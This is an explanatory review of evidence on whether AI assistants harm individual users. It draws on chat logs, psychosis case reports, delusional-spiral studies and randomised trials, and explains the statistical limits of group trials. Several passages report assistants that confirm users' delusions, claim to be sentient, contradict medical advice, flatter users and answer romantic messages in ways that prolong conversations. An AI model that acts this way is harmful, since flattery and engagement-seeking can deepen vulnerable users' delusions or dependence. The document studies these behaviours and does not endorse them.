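Phang and colleagues attached their labels to internal user identifiers, so they could follow power users over time. For each person, they calculated the daily share of conversations containing each sign, such as the use of pet names, and fitted a straight line to each sign's daily shares to see whether it became more or less common. Among people with at least 14 days of use, most lines were flat or falling, but a small group's were rising.

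Unlike a platform total, these slopes describe individual users, but they are rough. A line through 14 days can tilt by chance, so some users would appear to rise and others to fall even if nobody changed. If someone grew attached to ChatGPT and then lost interest, the line might be flat. Researchers also chose power users because they had a day of exceptionally heavy use, so some of the falling slopes may show people returning to normal.

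A rising slope would not show what caused it either. A man going through a divorce might talk to ChatGPT about his feelings more each week whether it was helping him, harming him or doing neither. Phang and colleagues write that they knew too little about users to separate the model's influence from life events, and they ran a randomised trial alongside the log analysis.

### Case reports and the order of events

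Doctors who publish case reports know much more about a patient's life, and sometimes have the patient's messages. Three reports from 2026 describe people with delusions who used AI assistants heavily or whose beliefs an assistant confirmed, but the order of events and the other possible causes differ from case to case.

*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who arrived at hospital with delusions of grandeur and hallucinations. Her parents found thousands of messages between her and an AI assistant, starting three months earlier. The assistant had told her that someone she liked returned her feelings, and when she asked about past lives, its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. But she also had a mild fever and a fast heartbeat after a week of cold symptoms and total insomnia, so her doctors had to investigate physical causes.

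*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who believed that online media were sending him coded messages. Doctors diagnosed psychosis and prescribed medication. Over the following weeks he improved little and began to spend most evenings alone with an AI assistant. Because his illness came first, the assistant can't have started it, but it may have hindered his recovery.

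*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose doctors attributed his mania to drugs. In excerpts from his conversations, the chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice. Even if drugs caused his illness, the chatbot could have made him harder to treat.

In such cases, a dated log shows whether a belief appeared first in the user's messages or in the assistant's, and whether the assistant challenged it. It also preserves the exact words the user read, which a survey about "AI use" does not. If an assistant agreed that a user had special powers and the user then announced a plan based on those powers, the log supports a specific account of how harm could occur.

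A log can't show what would have happened without the assistant. The girl might have become just as ill, with different delusions. Television and radio have long supplied the content of delusions without necessarily causing them. A log also doesn't record conversations with other assistants or what happened offline, including sleep, drugs and arguments. The user's beliefs are uncertain too, because someone who writes that she is a prophet may be playing a role.

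### How cases are selected

Case reports also can't show how common such events are, because doctors publish the cases they find striking. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, published in October 2026, systematically searched the records of 215,712 mental health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center for people with a psychotic disorder whose notes contained AI-related words. The researchers read those notes and judged that an assistant had worsened psychosis in 28 patients, or 0.013% of the 215,712.

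In 18 of the 28, the assistant had amplified existing symptoms, and in three it had triggered symptoms in people who had been healthy. These categories depend on a judgement about how the patient would have fared without the assistant, which medical records don't contain. The count also misses patients whose doctors never asked about AI. It can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 0.07%, because one is a share of patients over more than three years and the other is a share of ChatGPT users in one week.

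Dolan (2026) reports in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* that 61% of the cases were in their first episode of psychosis. This may help doctors decide which patients to ask about their use of AI assistants, but estimating a newly ill patient's risk would require knowing how many such patients used assistants without getting worse.

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied far more detailed records of far fewer people. They collected 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 users, many of whom came from a support group for people who believe that AI harmed them. They drew up 28 categories of message and used a language model to apply them. Users expressed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and assistants presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs.

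After a user expressed romantic interest, the assistant was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within the next three messages. Conversations also continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side. Moore and colleagues suggest that such messages may keep people talking, but people already absorbed in a conversation may also be more likely to write them.

Everyone in the study had reported harm or had a relative who did, and the researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion. The study therefore can't show whether flattery or claims of sentience make delusions more likely. If the assistant flattered unharmed users just as often, flattery alone would not explain why these 19 users became deluded. Moore and colleagues also had no official diagnoses or later health records for most participants.

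### Who influences whom

A log this long makes it possible to estimate how strongly each side's messages predict the other's. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, did this for 19 users from the same project, with about 20,000 messages per person. A simplified form of their equation for the user's next message is

*log-odds of a delusional message = α + β<sub>A</sub> z<sub>A</sub> + β<sub>U</sub> z<sub>U</sub>*

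α sets the user's baseline. The term *z<sub>A</sub>* is the accumulated influence of the assistant's earlier delusional messages, and *z<sub>U</sub>* is the accumulated influence of the user's own. Each new delusional message raises one of these terms, which then shrinks by a constant proportion with each further user message. The β terms convert this influence into a change in the log-odds. A matching equation describes the assistant's messages.

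| Influence | Strength (β) | Messages until half has faded |
|---|---|---|
| User on assistant | 5.68 | 0.46 |
| Assistant on user | 1.25 | 0.81 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 |
| Assistant on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 |

Users had a strong but brief influence on the assistant, whose influence on them was weaker but lasted longer. Delusional content persisted mainly because the assistant stayed consistent with what it had already written. The researchers' statistical model fitted the data much worse when they removed the assistant's influence on the user from it.

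The model also lets each influence vary from person to person. The assistant's influence on the user had a mean of 1.25 and a standard deviation of 0.62, so it was probably positive for nearly everyone in this group. This estimate is closer to a person-specific result than any platform total, but 19 people are too few to estimate the variation well.

In this model, one series "influences" another if adding it improves predictions based on the second series' past alone. Economists call this Granger causality. A real influence should produce this pattern, because causes come before their effects, but other things can produce it too. Suppose a user is becoming manic. The assistant responds to everything in his messages, including hints that a yes-or-no label misses. Its replies could then help predict his next delusional message because they reflect his condition, even if they don't affect it.

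When the language model labeled a user's message as delusional, the majority of human raters agreed only about two-thirds of the time. An experiment that varied the assistant's replies would be more convincing, but Mehta and colleagues consider it unethical to provoke delusions for research.

Even without an experiment, long conversation histories can improve how companies test assistants. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues for judging an assistant's safety by how users change over days or weeks, because serious harm rarely begins with a single message. A test that scores one reply at a time would miss gradual escalation across an assistant's replies.

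### Linking logs to later outcomes

Most of these limits come from having a log without a separate record of how the user fared. Suppose the accountant gave researchers her complete log and took a monthly reasoning test without her assistant. They could use the log, rather than her memory, to check whether her scores fell after months in which she delegated more work. With medical records, they could find out how many users flagged for psychosis later needed treatment and how many had been flagged wrongly. Tiredness or a new job could still affect both the accountant's use and her scores, but researchers could ask her about them.

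Researchers can already study some individual users' histories. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people used their right of access under European data protection law to obtain their ChatGPT histories, donated them and completed a survey. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) linked ChatGPT histories to the same people's records on Prolific, a website for paid research studies. Of 2,884 eligible people, 767 donated their histories in the original study, and researchers received 425 histories at follow-up, or 15% of those eligible.

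People who share their logs may also differ from those who don't. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), Character.AI users with higher well-being were less likely to donate their conversations, while those who disclosed more about themselves were more likely to. The researchers adjusted for this statistically, but only for characteristics they had measured. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) notes that companies hold much of this material. Because they have all their users' logs, they could avoid relying on volunteers. Moore and colleagues want them to share anonymised records of harm, including borderline cases, with independent researchers and health authorities.

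Linking reduces users' privacy, because someone has to keep a key that connects each log to a person. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) kept no such key for the 36 students who donated their full histories. That protects the students, but nobody can now find out whether heavier users later got worse grades. Removing names only partly protects people, since months of messages about someone's job, illness and family may still identify them, and may expose relatives who never agreed to take part.

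Phang and colleagues reduced the risk by storing only the labels and user identifiers for their analysis, not the conversations. Labels can also be sensitive. Mehta and colleagues warn that others could use methods like theirs to find vulnerable users and exploit them. They plan to release their labels without the text, dates or original identifiers, which will also prevent other researchers from matching a user's delusional messages to a later diagnosis.

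## What a group trial can say about its members

A conversation log can't show how a user would have fared without the assistant. A randomised trial provides that comparison on average, because it estimates the average treatment effect, which is the mean of the assistant's effects on each person.

A trial is more informative about individuals than a survey, because survey correlations mix lasting differences between people with changes within them. If the average effect in a population is +5 points, some people gain 5 points or more, so the assistant can't be harming everyone. The trial doesn't show who gains or how many people do.

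### One treatment at one time

The calculation relies on the stable unit treatment value assumption, which requires a person's observed score to equal the score for the condition she received (Nestler and Salditt, 2024, *Comparing type 1 and type 2 error rates of different tests*). In practice, one participant's condition must not affect another's score, and the treatment must be the same for everyone who receives it.

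Trials of assistants can easily break both requirements. A student with an assistant may pass its answers to a friend in the other group, which shrinks the measured difference between the groups. Some participants may request a finished report while others ask for criticism of a draft, and the company may replace the model halfway through the trial. The result is then an average over several treatments, and it is a poor guide to the effect on the accountant if her own use is very different from that mixture.

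The effect a trial finds also depends on when it is measured. In *Personal perils* (2018), the statistician Stephen Senn describes a trial in which over 3,000 patients with an inflamed, ulcerated oesophagus took one of two drugs. The shares of patients who had healed differed by 8.7 percentage points after four weeks, but by only 4.8 after eight. Senn suggests that either drug might eventually heal everyone, with the two differing only in speed. An AI assistant that helps beginners learn a program in one month instead of three would likewise show a large effect after a month and perhaps none after a year. The accountant could use either result as a forecast only if the effect were stable over the period she cares about.

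### Compared with what?

Every treatment effect is relative to an alternative. Tappin (2026), in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, argues that the choice of alternative can change the sign of an assistant's effect as well as its size. In one of his examples, researchers randomly assigned people to spend 15 minutes talking to GPT-3, talking to a stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. Loneliness fell by about the same amount in the first two groups and did not fall in the others. Talking to GPT-3 reduced loneliness compared with watching YouTube, but made little difference compared with talking to a stranger. The researchers did not test time with friends or family, which might have worked better than talking to GPT-3 or a stranger.

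Tappin makes the same point about an experiment on flattery. Participants discussed a real personal conflict with an assistant that tended to take their side or with one that did not. Those with the flattering assistant were more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise. This shows the effect of more flattery compared with less, but not how assistants affect people who would otherwise have confided in a spouse, who might also have taken their side.

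Users also differ in what they would do without the assistant. Suppose two people feel equally calm after talking to an assistant about a bad day. One would otherwise have phoned her sister, and the other would have lain awake worrying. The assistant may have harmed the first and helped the second, although they reacted to it identically. A trial that gives everyone the same alternative, such as YouTube, removes this difference, but its result may then apply to neither of them. If researchers tell the comparison group to go without an assistant, people will do what they normally do, which the researchers may never learn.

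Tappin therefore wants better evidence on what assistants replace, and for whom. The answer may change as more people use assistants, because the friend a user would otherwise have called may be busy using one too. A similar problem arises in law. The European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative systems that lead people to take "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken" and that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Tappin found nothing in the Act or its guidelines that specifies which alternative to compare with.

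### The share of people harmed

Suppose a trial satisfies every assumption and finds that 50% of people solve a problem unaided and 60% solve it with an assistant. This result does not show that the assistant helped 10% of people and made no difference to the rest. Senn (2019) found this inference in a summary of 23 studies of headache treatment. Two hours after taking paracetamol, 59% of patients had at most a mild headache, compared with 49% after a placebo, and the summary concluded that 10% of patients had benefited.

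To see why this doesn't follow, divide people into four kinds. Some would solve the problem either way, and some would fail either way. The assistant helps those who would solve it only with the assistant, and harms those who would solve it only without. The trial's two results then give two equations:

*solve either way + harmed = 50%*

*solve either way + helped = 60%*

Subtracting the first from the second gives

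*helped − harmed = 10%*

The trial therefore determines the difference between the share of people helped and the share harmed, but not either share itself. People harmed by the assistant are those who would succeed without it but fail with it. Since 50% succeed without it and 40% fail with it, the share harmed is between 0% and 40%. The share helped is 10 percentage points higher, so it is between 10% and 50%. All three populations below would produce the same trial result.

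| Population | Solve either way | Helped | Harmed | Fail either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody harmed | 50% | 10% | 0% | 40% |
| The two outcomes are unrelated | 30% | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| As many harmed as possible | 10% | 50% | 40% | 0% |

If *p<sub>c</sub>* is the success rate without the assistant and *p<sub>t</sub>* the rate with it, the general rule is

*max(0, p<sub>c</sub> − p<sub>t</sub>) ≤ share harmed ≤ min(p<sub>c</sub>, 1 − p<sub>t</sub>)*

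*What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) proved that these limits are sharp, meaning that every value between them is compatible with the data. The limits follow from much older inequalities named after Maurice Fréchet and Wassily Hoeffding, which economists had already applied to social programmes. *Making the Most Out Of Social Experiments* (Clements, Heckman and Smith, 1994) showed that even an ideal experiment generally determines only the mean of the individual effects, not their median or distribution.

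*Sharp Bounds on the Distribution of Treatment Effects and Their Statistical Inference* (Fan and Park, 2010) explains why randomisation doesn't solve this problem. The two groups show how outcomes are distributed with and without the treatment, but nobody belongs to both, so the data don't show how any one person's outcome with the treatment compares with their outcome without it. A trial with a million participants would measure the 50% and the 60% almost perfectly, but the share harmed could still be anything from 0% to 40%.

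The range is narrower when success or failure is nearly certain in one condition. In the trial of oesophagus drugs, 87.3% of patients healed on the older drug and 92.1% on the newer one, so at most 7.9% could have healed only on the older drug. Senn points out that even this small range matters. If the true share is zero, doctors should give everyone the newer drug, unless the older one is cheaper or easier to tolerate. If it is 7.9%, every patient would heal on at least one of the drugs, and doctors could heal them all if they had a test to show which drug each patient needed.

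Counting successes can also hide effects that don't change whether a person succeeds. Suppose exam marks have a standard deviation of 12 and half of all candidates pass unaided. If an assistant adds exactly 3 marks to everyone's score, the pass rate rises to about 60%, so only about a tenth of candidates get a different result even though all gained equally. Similarly, according to *Dont hold your breath* (Senn, 2017), the headache figures are compatible with paracetamol having the same effect on every headache.

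### The spread of effects on a score

Using the marks themselves avoids the arbitrary threshold, but it doesn't reveal how effects vary. Let σ<sub>t</sub> and σ<sub>c</sub> be the standard deviations of scores with and without the assistant, and let *r* be the correlation, across people, between the two scores that each person could have. The variance of the individual effects is

*Var(Y<sub>t</sub> − Y<sub>c</sub>) = σ<sub>t</sub>² + σ<sub>c</sub>² − 2rσ<sub>t</sub>σ<sub>c</sub>*

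The trial provides both standard deviations but can't provide *r*, because nobody has both scores. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 in each group, the variance of the effects is 200(1 − *r*), so their standard deviation can be anything from 0, when *r* is 1, to 20, when *r* is −1. Fan and Park credit these limits on the variance to James Heckman, Jeffrey Smith and Nancy Clements.

The next table adds an average gain of 5 points and assumes that individual effects follow a normal distribution.

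| Correlation between a person's two possible scores | Standard deviation of individual effects | Share of people harmed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.9 | 4.5 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 31% |
| 0 | 14.1 | 36% |
| −1 | 20 | 40% |

The range is even wider if we drop the assumption about individual effects and assume only that the scores in each group follow a normal distribution. Up to about 80% of people could then be harmed, according to Fan and Park's formula. At that upper limit, most people would lose a little and a minority would gain a great deal.

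The extreme cases are usually implausible. A correlation of −1 would mean that the best reasoners become the worst once they have an assistant. When Clements and colleagues analysed women's earnings and employment in a job training experiment, they obtained plausible results only by assuming a strong positive relation between a woman's outcomes with and without the programme. A high correlation is also a sensible guess for reasoning tests, but it comes from outside the trial, and it matters a great deal because the share harmed more than doubles when the correlation falls from 0.9 to 0.5. *Making The Most Out Of Programme Evaluations and Social Experiments* (Heckman, Smith and Clements, 1997), the published version of that work, reported that responses to programmes varied in ways that mattered, and that the classical inequalities alone gave little information about how much.

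### Comparing the variances of the two groups

If scores vary more or less with an assistant than without it, this suggests that the assistant affects people differently, because adding the same number of points to everyone's score would leave the variance unchanged. For example, if the standard deviation is 13 with the assistant and 10 without it, the formula above implies that individual effects have a standard deviation of at least 3.

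Equal variances are much less informative. In every row of the last table, scores have a standard deviation of 10 in both groups, so a comparison of variances would find nothing, even in the row where 40% of people are harmed. The reason is that

*Var(Y<sub>t</sub>) = Var(Y<sub>c</sub>) + Var(effect) + 2 Cov(Y<sub>c</sub>, effect)*

If people with low unaided scores gain more than people with high ones, the covariance between unaided scores and effects is negative and can cancel out the variance of the effects. This could happen with an assistant that helps weak performers and holds back strong ones.

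Trials are also usually too small to compare variances reliably. Nestler and Salditt simulated a treatment whose effect grew with the score a person would have had without it, which made the variance 1.56 times as large in the treated group. When scores were normally distributed, the most powerful tests detected the difference about a third of the time with 50 people per group and about 94% of the time with 250.

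These weaknesses affect the largest survey of this question among the medical sources here. In *Does evidence support the high expectations placed in precision medicine?*, Cortés, González and colleagues (2019) compared variances in 208 medical trials and found a statistically clear difference in 40. In 26 of those, the treated patients varied less. They consider the simplest explanation for equal variances to be that a treatment has the same effect on every patient, and infer that there may be less scope for tailoring treatments than many people assume. They acknowledge that effects can vary without changing the variance.

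One in five could also be too high, because variances can differ for other reasons. *Detecting Heterogeneity of Intervention Effects* (Mills, Higgins and colleagues, 2021) lists several, including participants who do not follow their assigned treatment and scales with a lowest or highest possible score. The paper reanalyses a trial of online therapy for depression, in which symptom scores after four months had a standard deviation of 11.2 with therapy and 13.5 without it. Some of this gap probably reflects a real difference in effects, since the therapy helped severely depressed people more. But nobody can score below zero on the questionnaire, so the scores of people who recover bunch together at the bottom. Scores would also bunch together at the top of a reasoning test if an assistant brought most users close to full marks.

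Mills and colleagues recommend pooling variances from many trials, and then looking for the traits that explain any difference.

### Averages for people who share a trait

If researchers record a trait before the trial begins, they can estimate the average effect separately for people who have it and people who don't. For example, if half the participants in the problem-solving trial were novices and half were experts, researchers could estimate one average effect for the novices and another for the experts.

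| Group | Solve unaided | Solve with assistant | Possible share harmed | Possible share helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 20% | 50% | 0% to 20% | 30% to 50% |
| Experts | 80% | 70% | 10% to 30% | 0% to 20% |
| Everyone | 50% | 60% | 5% to 25% | 15% to 35% |

The overall success rates are still 50% and 60%, but the share harmed now lies between 5% and 25% instead of between 0% and 40%. The assistant therefore harmed some people, which the overall rates alone could not show. Kallus proved that applying the limits within each group and averaging them works in general, because it uses more of the available information.

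If the accountant is an expert, the figure for experts is a better guide for her than the overall one. But it is still an average, and up to a fifth of experts might solve the problem only with the assistant. The best rule this trial can supply is that novices use the assistant and experts don't. If everyone followed it, up to 20% of people could still do better by breaking it, according to Kallus's formula. A subgroup result would hold for each member only if everyone who shares the measured traits reacted alike, a condition called conditional ergodicity. *We all have secret futures*, by the statistician behind statsepi, therefore calls "personalised" a more exciting word for effects that are really "targeted" or "stratified".

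Subgroup effects are also hard to estimate. According to Mills and colleagues, detecting a difference between subgroups takes about four times as many participants as detecting an overall effect of similar size. Researchers who test many traits will find some differences by chance. Even a real difference between novices and experts would not prove that expertise caused it, because the trial randomly assigned the assistant but not expertise. Experts might be older or ask for different kinds of help.

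### Responders and chance

Doctors often sort patients into "responders" and "non-responders" by whether they improved. *Statistical pitfalls of personalized medicine* (Senn, 2018) warns that such labels can give false hope about tailoring drugs to individuals. An excerpt in the Genetic Literacy Project's *The problem with personalized medicine is that statistics are being misinterpreted* (2018) gives Senn's example of patients who tried two doses of a drug. Twenty responded to both doses, 29 to neither, 14 only to the higher dose and eight only to the lower dose. The last result makes little sense if response is a fixed trait, since more of a drug should not stop it from working. Senn's explanation is that the same person may respond on one occasion and not on another.

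In an asthma example from *Individual response to treatment* (Senn, 2004), each of 32 patients takes two drugs in turn, and 24 of them breathe out at least 200 millilitres more air in one second on one drug than on the other. As with counts of people whose test scores improve, random error could produce this split even if the better drug gave every patient the same benefit, so it could be misleading to label three quarters of the patients "responders".

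Chance also affects what it means for an assistant to harm someone. In the population where the two outcomes were unrelated, the assistant harmed 20% of people. That could happen if everyone had a 50% chance of solving the problem unaided and a 60% chance with the assistant, with luck deciding each attempt. The assistant would then improve everyone's chances equally, and a different 20% would do worse with it next time. If the same 20% did worse every time, they would have good reason to stop using it. A trial that tests each person once can't distinguish these cases.

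Senn therefore wants researchers to give each patient each treatment more than once, for example paracetamol for two headaches and a placebo for two others. He suspects that such trials would often show less variation between patients than doctors expect. If so, patients would benefit more from better drugs than from better ways of choosing among existing ones.

In *Causal processes in psychology are heterogeneous*, Bolger, Zee and colleagues (2019) start from the opposite expectation, recommending that researchers assume effects vary between people unless the data suggest otherwise. They complain that experimenters either ignore this variation or treat it as uninteresting error, and they used four experiments with repeated measurements to show that researchers can estimate it. Their evidence largely meets Senn's demand, because each person's repeated responses let researchers separate lasting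 differences from momentary ones. In drug research, *Estimating heterogeneity of treatment effect in psychiatric clinical trials* found signs that effects varied in an antidepressant trial, but none in three trials of antipsychotics for schizophrenia.

Bolger's assumption seems the safer one for assistants. A patient takes a fixed dose of a drug, while a user decides what to ask an assistant, how much to rely on it and whether to check its answers. These choices are a reason to expect effects to differ between users, but they don't show how large the differences are or which users an assistant harms.

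The average is still useful to someone with no results of her own. *Understanding Variation in Sets of N-of-1 Trials* (Araujo, Julious and Senn, 2016) recommends using the estimate from other patients when doctors know a lot about those patients and can't experiment on the one they are treating. By that reasoning, the accountant's best single guess is the average effect among people like her. The trial can't show how far her own effect is likely to be from that guess.

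## Group trials of assistants

If the accountant's best guess is the average effect among people like her, a trial is most useful to her when it compares the options she is choosing between and its participants use assistants roughly as she does. Trials differ widely in which options they compare and how their participants use assistants.

### Assigning conversations and taking assistants away

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 981 people to different ways of talking to a chatbot for four weeks. Participants typed, spoke to a neutral voice or spoke to an engaging one, and their conversations were personal, non-personal or open-ended. The researchers measured loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. In the revised version of their paper,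 they report no significant effects of the assigned conditions. (Some later work still credits the trial with such effects. Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026), in *The User-In-Context Framework*, cite it as evidence that voice and topic influence emotional dependence.)

Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. Although this result comes from a randomised trial, the amount of use was not randomised, so it is the same kind of evidence as a survey correlation.

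The lack of significant effects doesn't rule out small effects, or opposite effects that cancel out across users. If participants were split evenly among the three modes, each mode had 327 people, and a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two groups of that size would often not be statistically significant.

Zhao and colleagues instead took assistants away from people who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, 84% of them mostly for productivity. The trial ran in two waves between May and July 2026, with 105 people in the first and 520 in the second. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services for 14 days in one group and for one day in the other.

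Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group. That group also reported more in-person contact (0.18) and more social support (0.10), but mood and time spent working did not clearly differ between the groups. The 95% interval for loneliness, calculated from the published figures, is roughly −0.19 to −0.01, so the true average effect could be close to zero.

Even if the effect were exactly 0.10 for everyone, only about 54% of the 14-day group would be less lonely than the typical member of the other group. If individual effects instead varied around the same average with a standard deviation of 0.3, about 37% of users would be lonelier without assistants.

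Zhao and colleagues asked the 14-day group how their social lives had changed. About 42% of the answers described an improvement, another 42% little or no change, and 9% a worse or mixed result. Some people wrote that they had asked relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from an assistant. The answers suggest that people reacted differently, but participants were comparing the two weeks with their memories of earlier weeks. Any improvement may also have had another cause, such as a visit from friends.

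Participants also completed eleven daily surveys. The 14-day group reported more social interactions each day, and the gap between the groups widened as the block went on. People may need time to find substitutes for an assistant, in which case a shorter trial would have underestimated the effect. The daily surveys could in principle show how each person changed, but only one came before the block, which is too few to establish how much a person's social life normally varies.

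People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more from the block. This may mean that assistants gradually displace human contact, but early adopters may also differ from other users in ways unrelated to how long they have had an account.

The trial has several limitations. Participants knew which group they were in, and 86% of the 14-day group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group. The trial also included only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so it may have left out the users most dependent on their assistants.

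### Do the two trials conflict?

Fang and colleagues tested whether the way people talk to a chatbot matters, while Zhao and colleagues tested whether having an assistant matters at all. The way people talk to a chatbot could make no difference even if having one does. Zhao and colleagues describe the participants in Fang's trial as new adopters, whereas their own participants already used ChatGPT every day.

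Zhao and colleagues found almost no relation between participants' daily hours of use and how much they benefited from the block. If more hours with an assistant caused more loneliness, as the two findings together might suggest, the heaviest users should have benefited most. The result is only modest evidence against that idea, because participants estimated their own hours and a trial of this size could miss a weak relation.

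Two other trials show that an assistant's measured effect depends heavily on what it is compared with. Researchers at the University of British Columbia (UBC) randomly assigned 300 first-semester students to text another student every day for two weeks, to message a chatbot or to write one sentence in a journal. Loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a student and by about 2% in each of the other groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that the researchers had designed the chatbot to be an ideal supportive friend. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial at several institutions, students who used an AI well-being programme became slightly less lonely than a control group.

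| Trial | Comparison | Result for loneliness |
|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Different ways of talking to a chatbot | No significant difference |
| Zhao and colleagues | 14 days without assistants or one day | Lower after 14 days without them |
| 404 Media on the UBC trial | Another student, a chatbot or a journal | Lowest after texting a student |
| *AI for Proactive Mental Health* | An AI well-being programme or a control condition | Slightly lower with the programme |

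Loneliness fell slightly in one study that gave people an AI product and in another that took assistants away. These results can both be correct because the first product was a programme designed to improve students' well-being, while the assistants in the second study answered questions a colleague might have answered. The accountant, who uses her assistant for work and is thinking of using it more, most resembles Zhao's participants. But they stopped using assistants altogether, and the effect of stopping may not be the opposite of the effect of adding an hour a day.

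### Warm and cold assistants

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how hard an assistant tried to befriend its users. Several of them worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI. The team made five versions of the same model using a steering vector, a list of numbers that can be added to or subtracted from a language model's internal activity in different amounts to change its behaviour. The coldest version was formal and distant, while the warmest joked, expressed simulated emotions and claimed to have had experiences of its own.

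In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to one of these versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed personal matters and the other half government policy. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions again roughly a month later.

Warm versions of the assistant were more engaging than cold ones by 11 points out of 100 at first, but by only 4 points in the twentieth session. Even so, people who talked to warm versions felt sadder, by 6 points on average, when each week's conversations ended, and were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. The assistant's warmth had no measurable effect on their emotional or social health.

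People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. The personal conversations may not have harmed them, because compared with people who had only one conversation, the policy group seemed to improve while the personal group stayed about the same. Kirk and colleagues also did not randomly assign people between the two trials, so the groups may have differed from the start.

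Moderately warm versions were the most appealing on average, which can happen even if most users prefer a colder or warmer one. Suppose one person would rate a cold, a moderate and a very warm assistant at 80, 70 and 20, and another would rate them at 20, 70 and 80. The moderate version has the highest average rating but is neither person's favourite. Each participant talked to only one version, so the trial could not show any individual's preferred level of warmth.

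### Sorting people by how they changed

Kirk and colleagues also looked for individual patterns. They fitted one line to each person's ratings of how likeable and engaging the assistant was ("liking") and another to their weekly sadness at the end of the conversations ("wanting"). They sorted people by whether each line rose or fell.

| | Liking rose | Liking fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Wanting rose** | 45.2% | 23.0% |
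| **Wanting fell** | 13.8% | 18.1% |

The paper interprets the 23.0% of participants who wanted the assistant more over time while liking it less as showing signals of dependency. It grouped people only by whether their wanting and liking rose or fell, so someone whose liking barely fell counts the same as someone whose liking fell sharply. Each person's trend in wanting is also based on only four weekly ratings. On average, wanting rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the assistant, so some people in the group may have been sad that the study was ending.

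In the trial, liking fell and wanting rose for 23% of people. A group of this size doesn't require a special type of user. Liking fell for 41% of people overall and wanting rose for 68%, so 28% would show both if the two changes were unrelated.

The randomised comparison is better evidence that warmth matters. Kirk and colleagues calculate that one extra person shows the dependency pattern for every 23 who talk to a warm version instead of a cold one. Their odds ratio implies that about 25% of people with warm versions showed the pattern, compared with about 21% with cold ones. This difference of 4 percentage points is a net effect, so by the same bounds as in the problem-solving trial, warmth could have produced the pattern in 4% to 25% of people and prevented it in up to 21%.

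After four weeks, people in the trial who had talked to warm versions also scored 4.9 points higher, out of 100, on questions about whether AI is actually conscious. Most participants still thought it was not. A single conversation produced no clear difference a month later. An average shift of 5 points could mean that nearly everyone moved slightly or that one person in ten moved by 50 points. The researchers asked these questions only at the end, so they could not calculate how far any participant's belief had moved.

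### Following personal advice

Another trial from the UK AI Security Institute tested what people do with an assistant's advice. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people talk to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies.

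Two to three weeks later, 76% of people in the advice groups said they had followed the assistant's advice, as did 60% of the control group. Even among people who had rated their problems as very severe, 62% said they had followed it. The advice temporarily lowered well-being but made no lasting difference compared with the control group.

The trial does not show that the advice was useless. The control group had a friendly conversation with an assistant, so the trial compared advice with small talk rather than with no conversation or a conversation with a friend. Participants also received different advice. If one person was advised to leave a bad job and another to leave a good one, and both did, both would count as having followed the advice, but the effects on their well-being could cancel out in the average.

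Averages are particularly poor at detecting rare harms. Luettgau and colleagues used a second AI system to check every reply and replace harmful ones before participants saw them. Without this filter, 22 participants, or about 1%, would have received at least one potentially harmful reply. If those replies had lowered the well-being of all 22 by a full standard deviation, the sample average would have fallen by only 0.01 standard deviations, which a trial of this size could not detect. The researchers also avoided studying heavy users or people in crisis. Their result is therefore reassuring about one ordinary conversation, but provides little evidence about the events described in case reports of psychosis.

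### Assistants that adapt to the user

In the advice trial, some versions of the assistant had access to personal details that users had provided. People who talked to these versions were slightly more likely to say they had followed the advice (78% compared with 74%). Many assistants now also remember earlier conversations, so each user's assistant gradually becomes different from everyone else's.

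In *Tailored to you*, researchers at Google DeepMind compared two kinds of personalisation. For five days, 992 people talked to an assistant about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. In one group, the assistant remembered earlier conversations. In another, it received a summary of a questionnaire that the user had completed. In the third, it had no personal information.

Users felt closer to the assistant with each session and rated it as more competent and useful, but these ratings rose about equally in all three groups, so personalisation seems to have made little difference. The researchers attribute the changes to repeated exposure. No group went without conversations, so familiarity with the questions could also have contributed. The analysis includes only people who finished all five sessions, so it excludes anyone who quit because they disliked the assistant.

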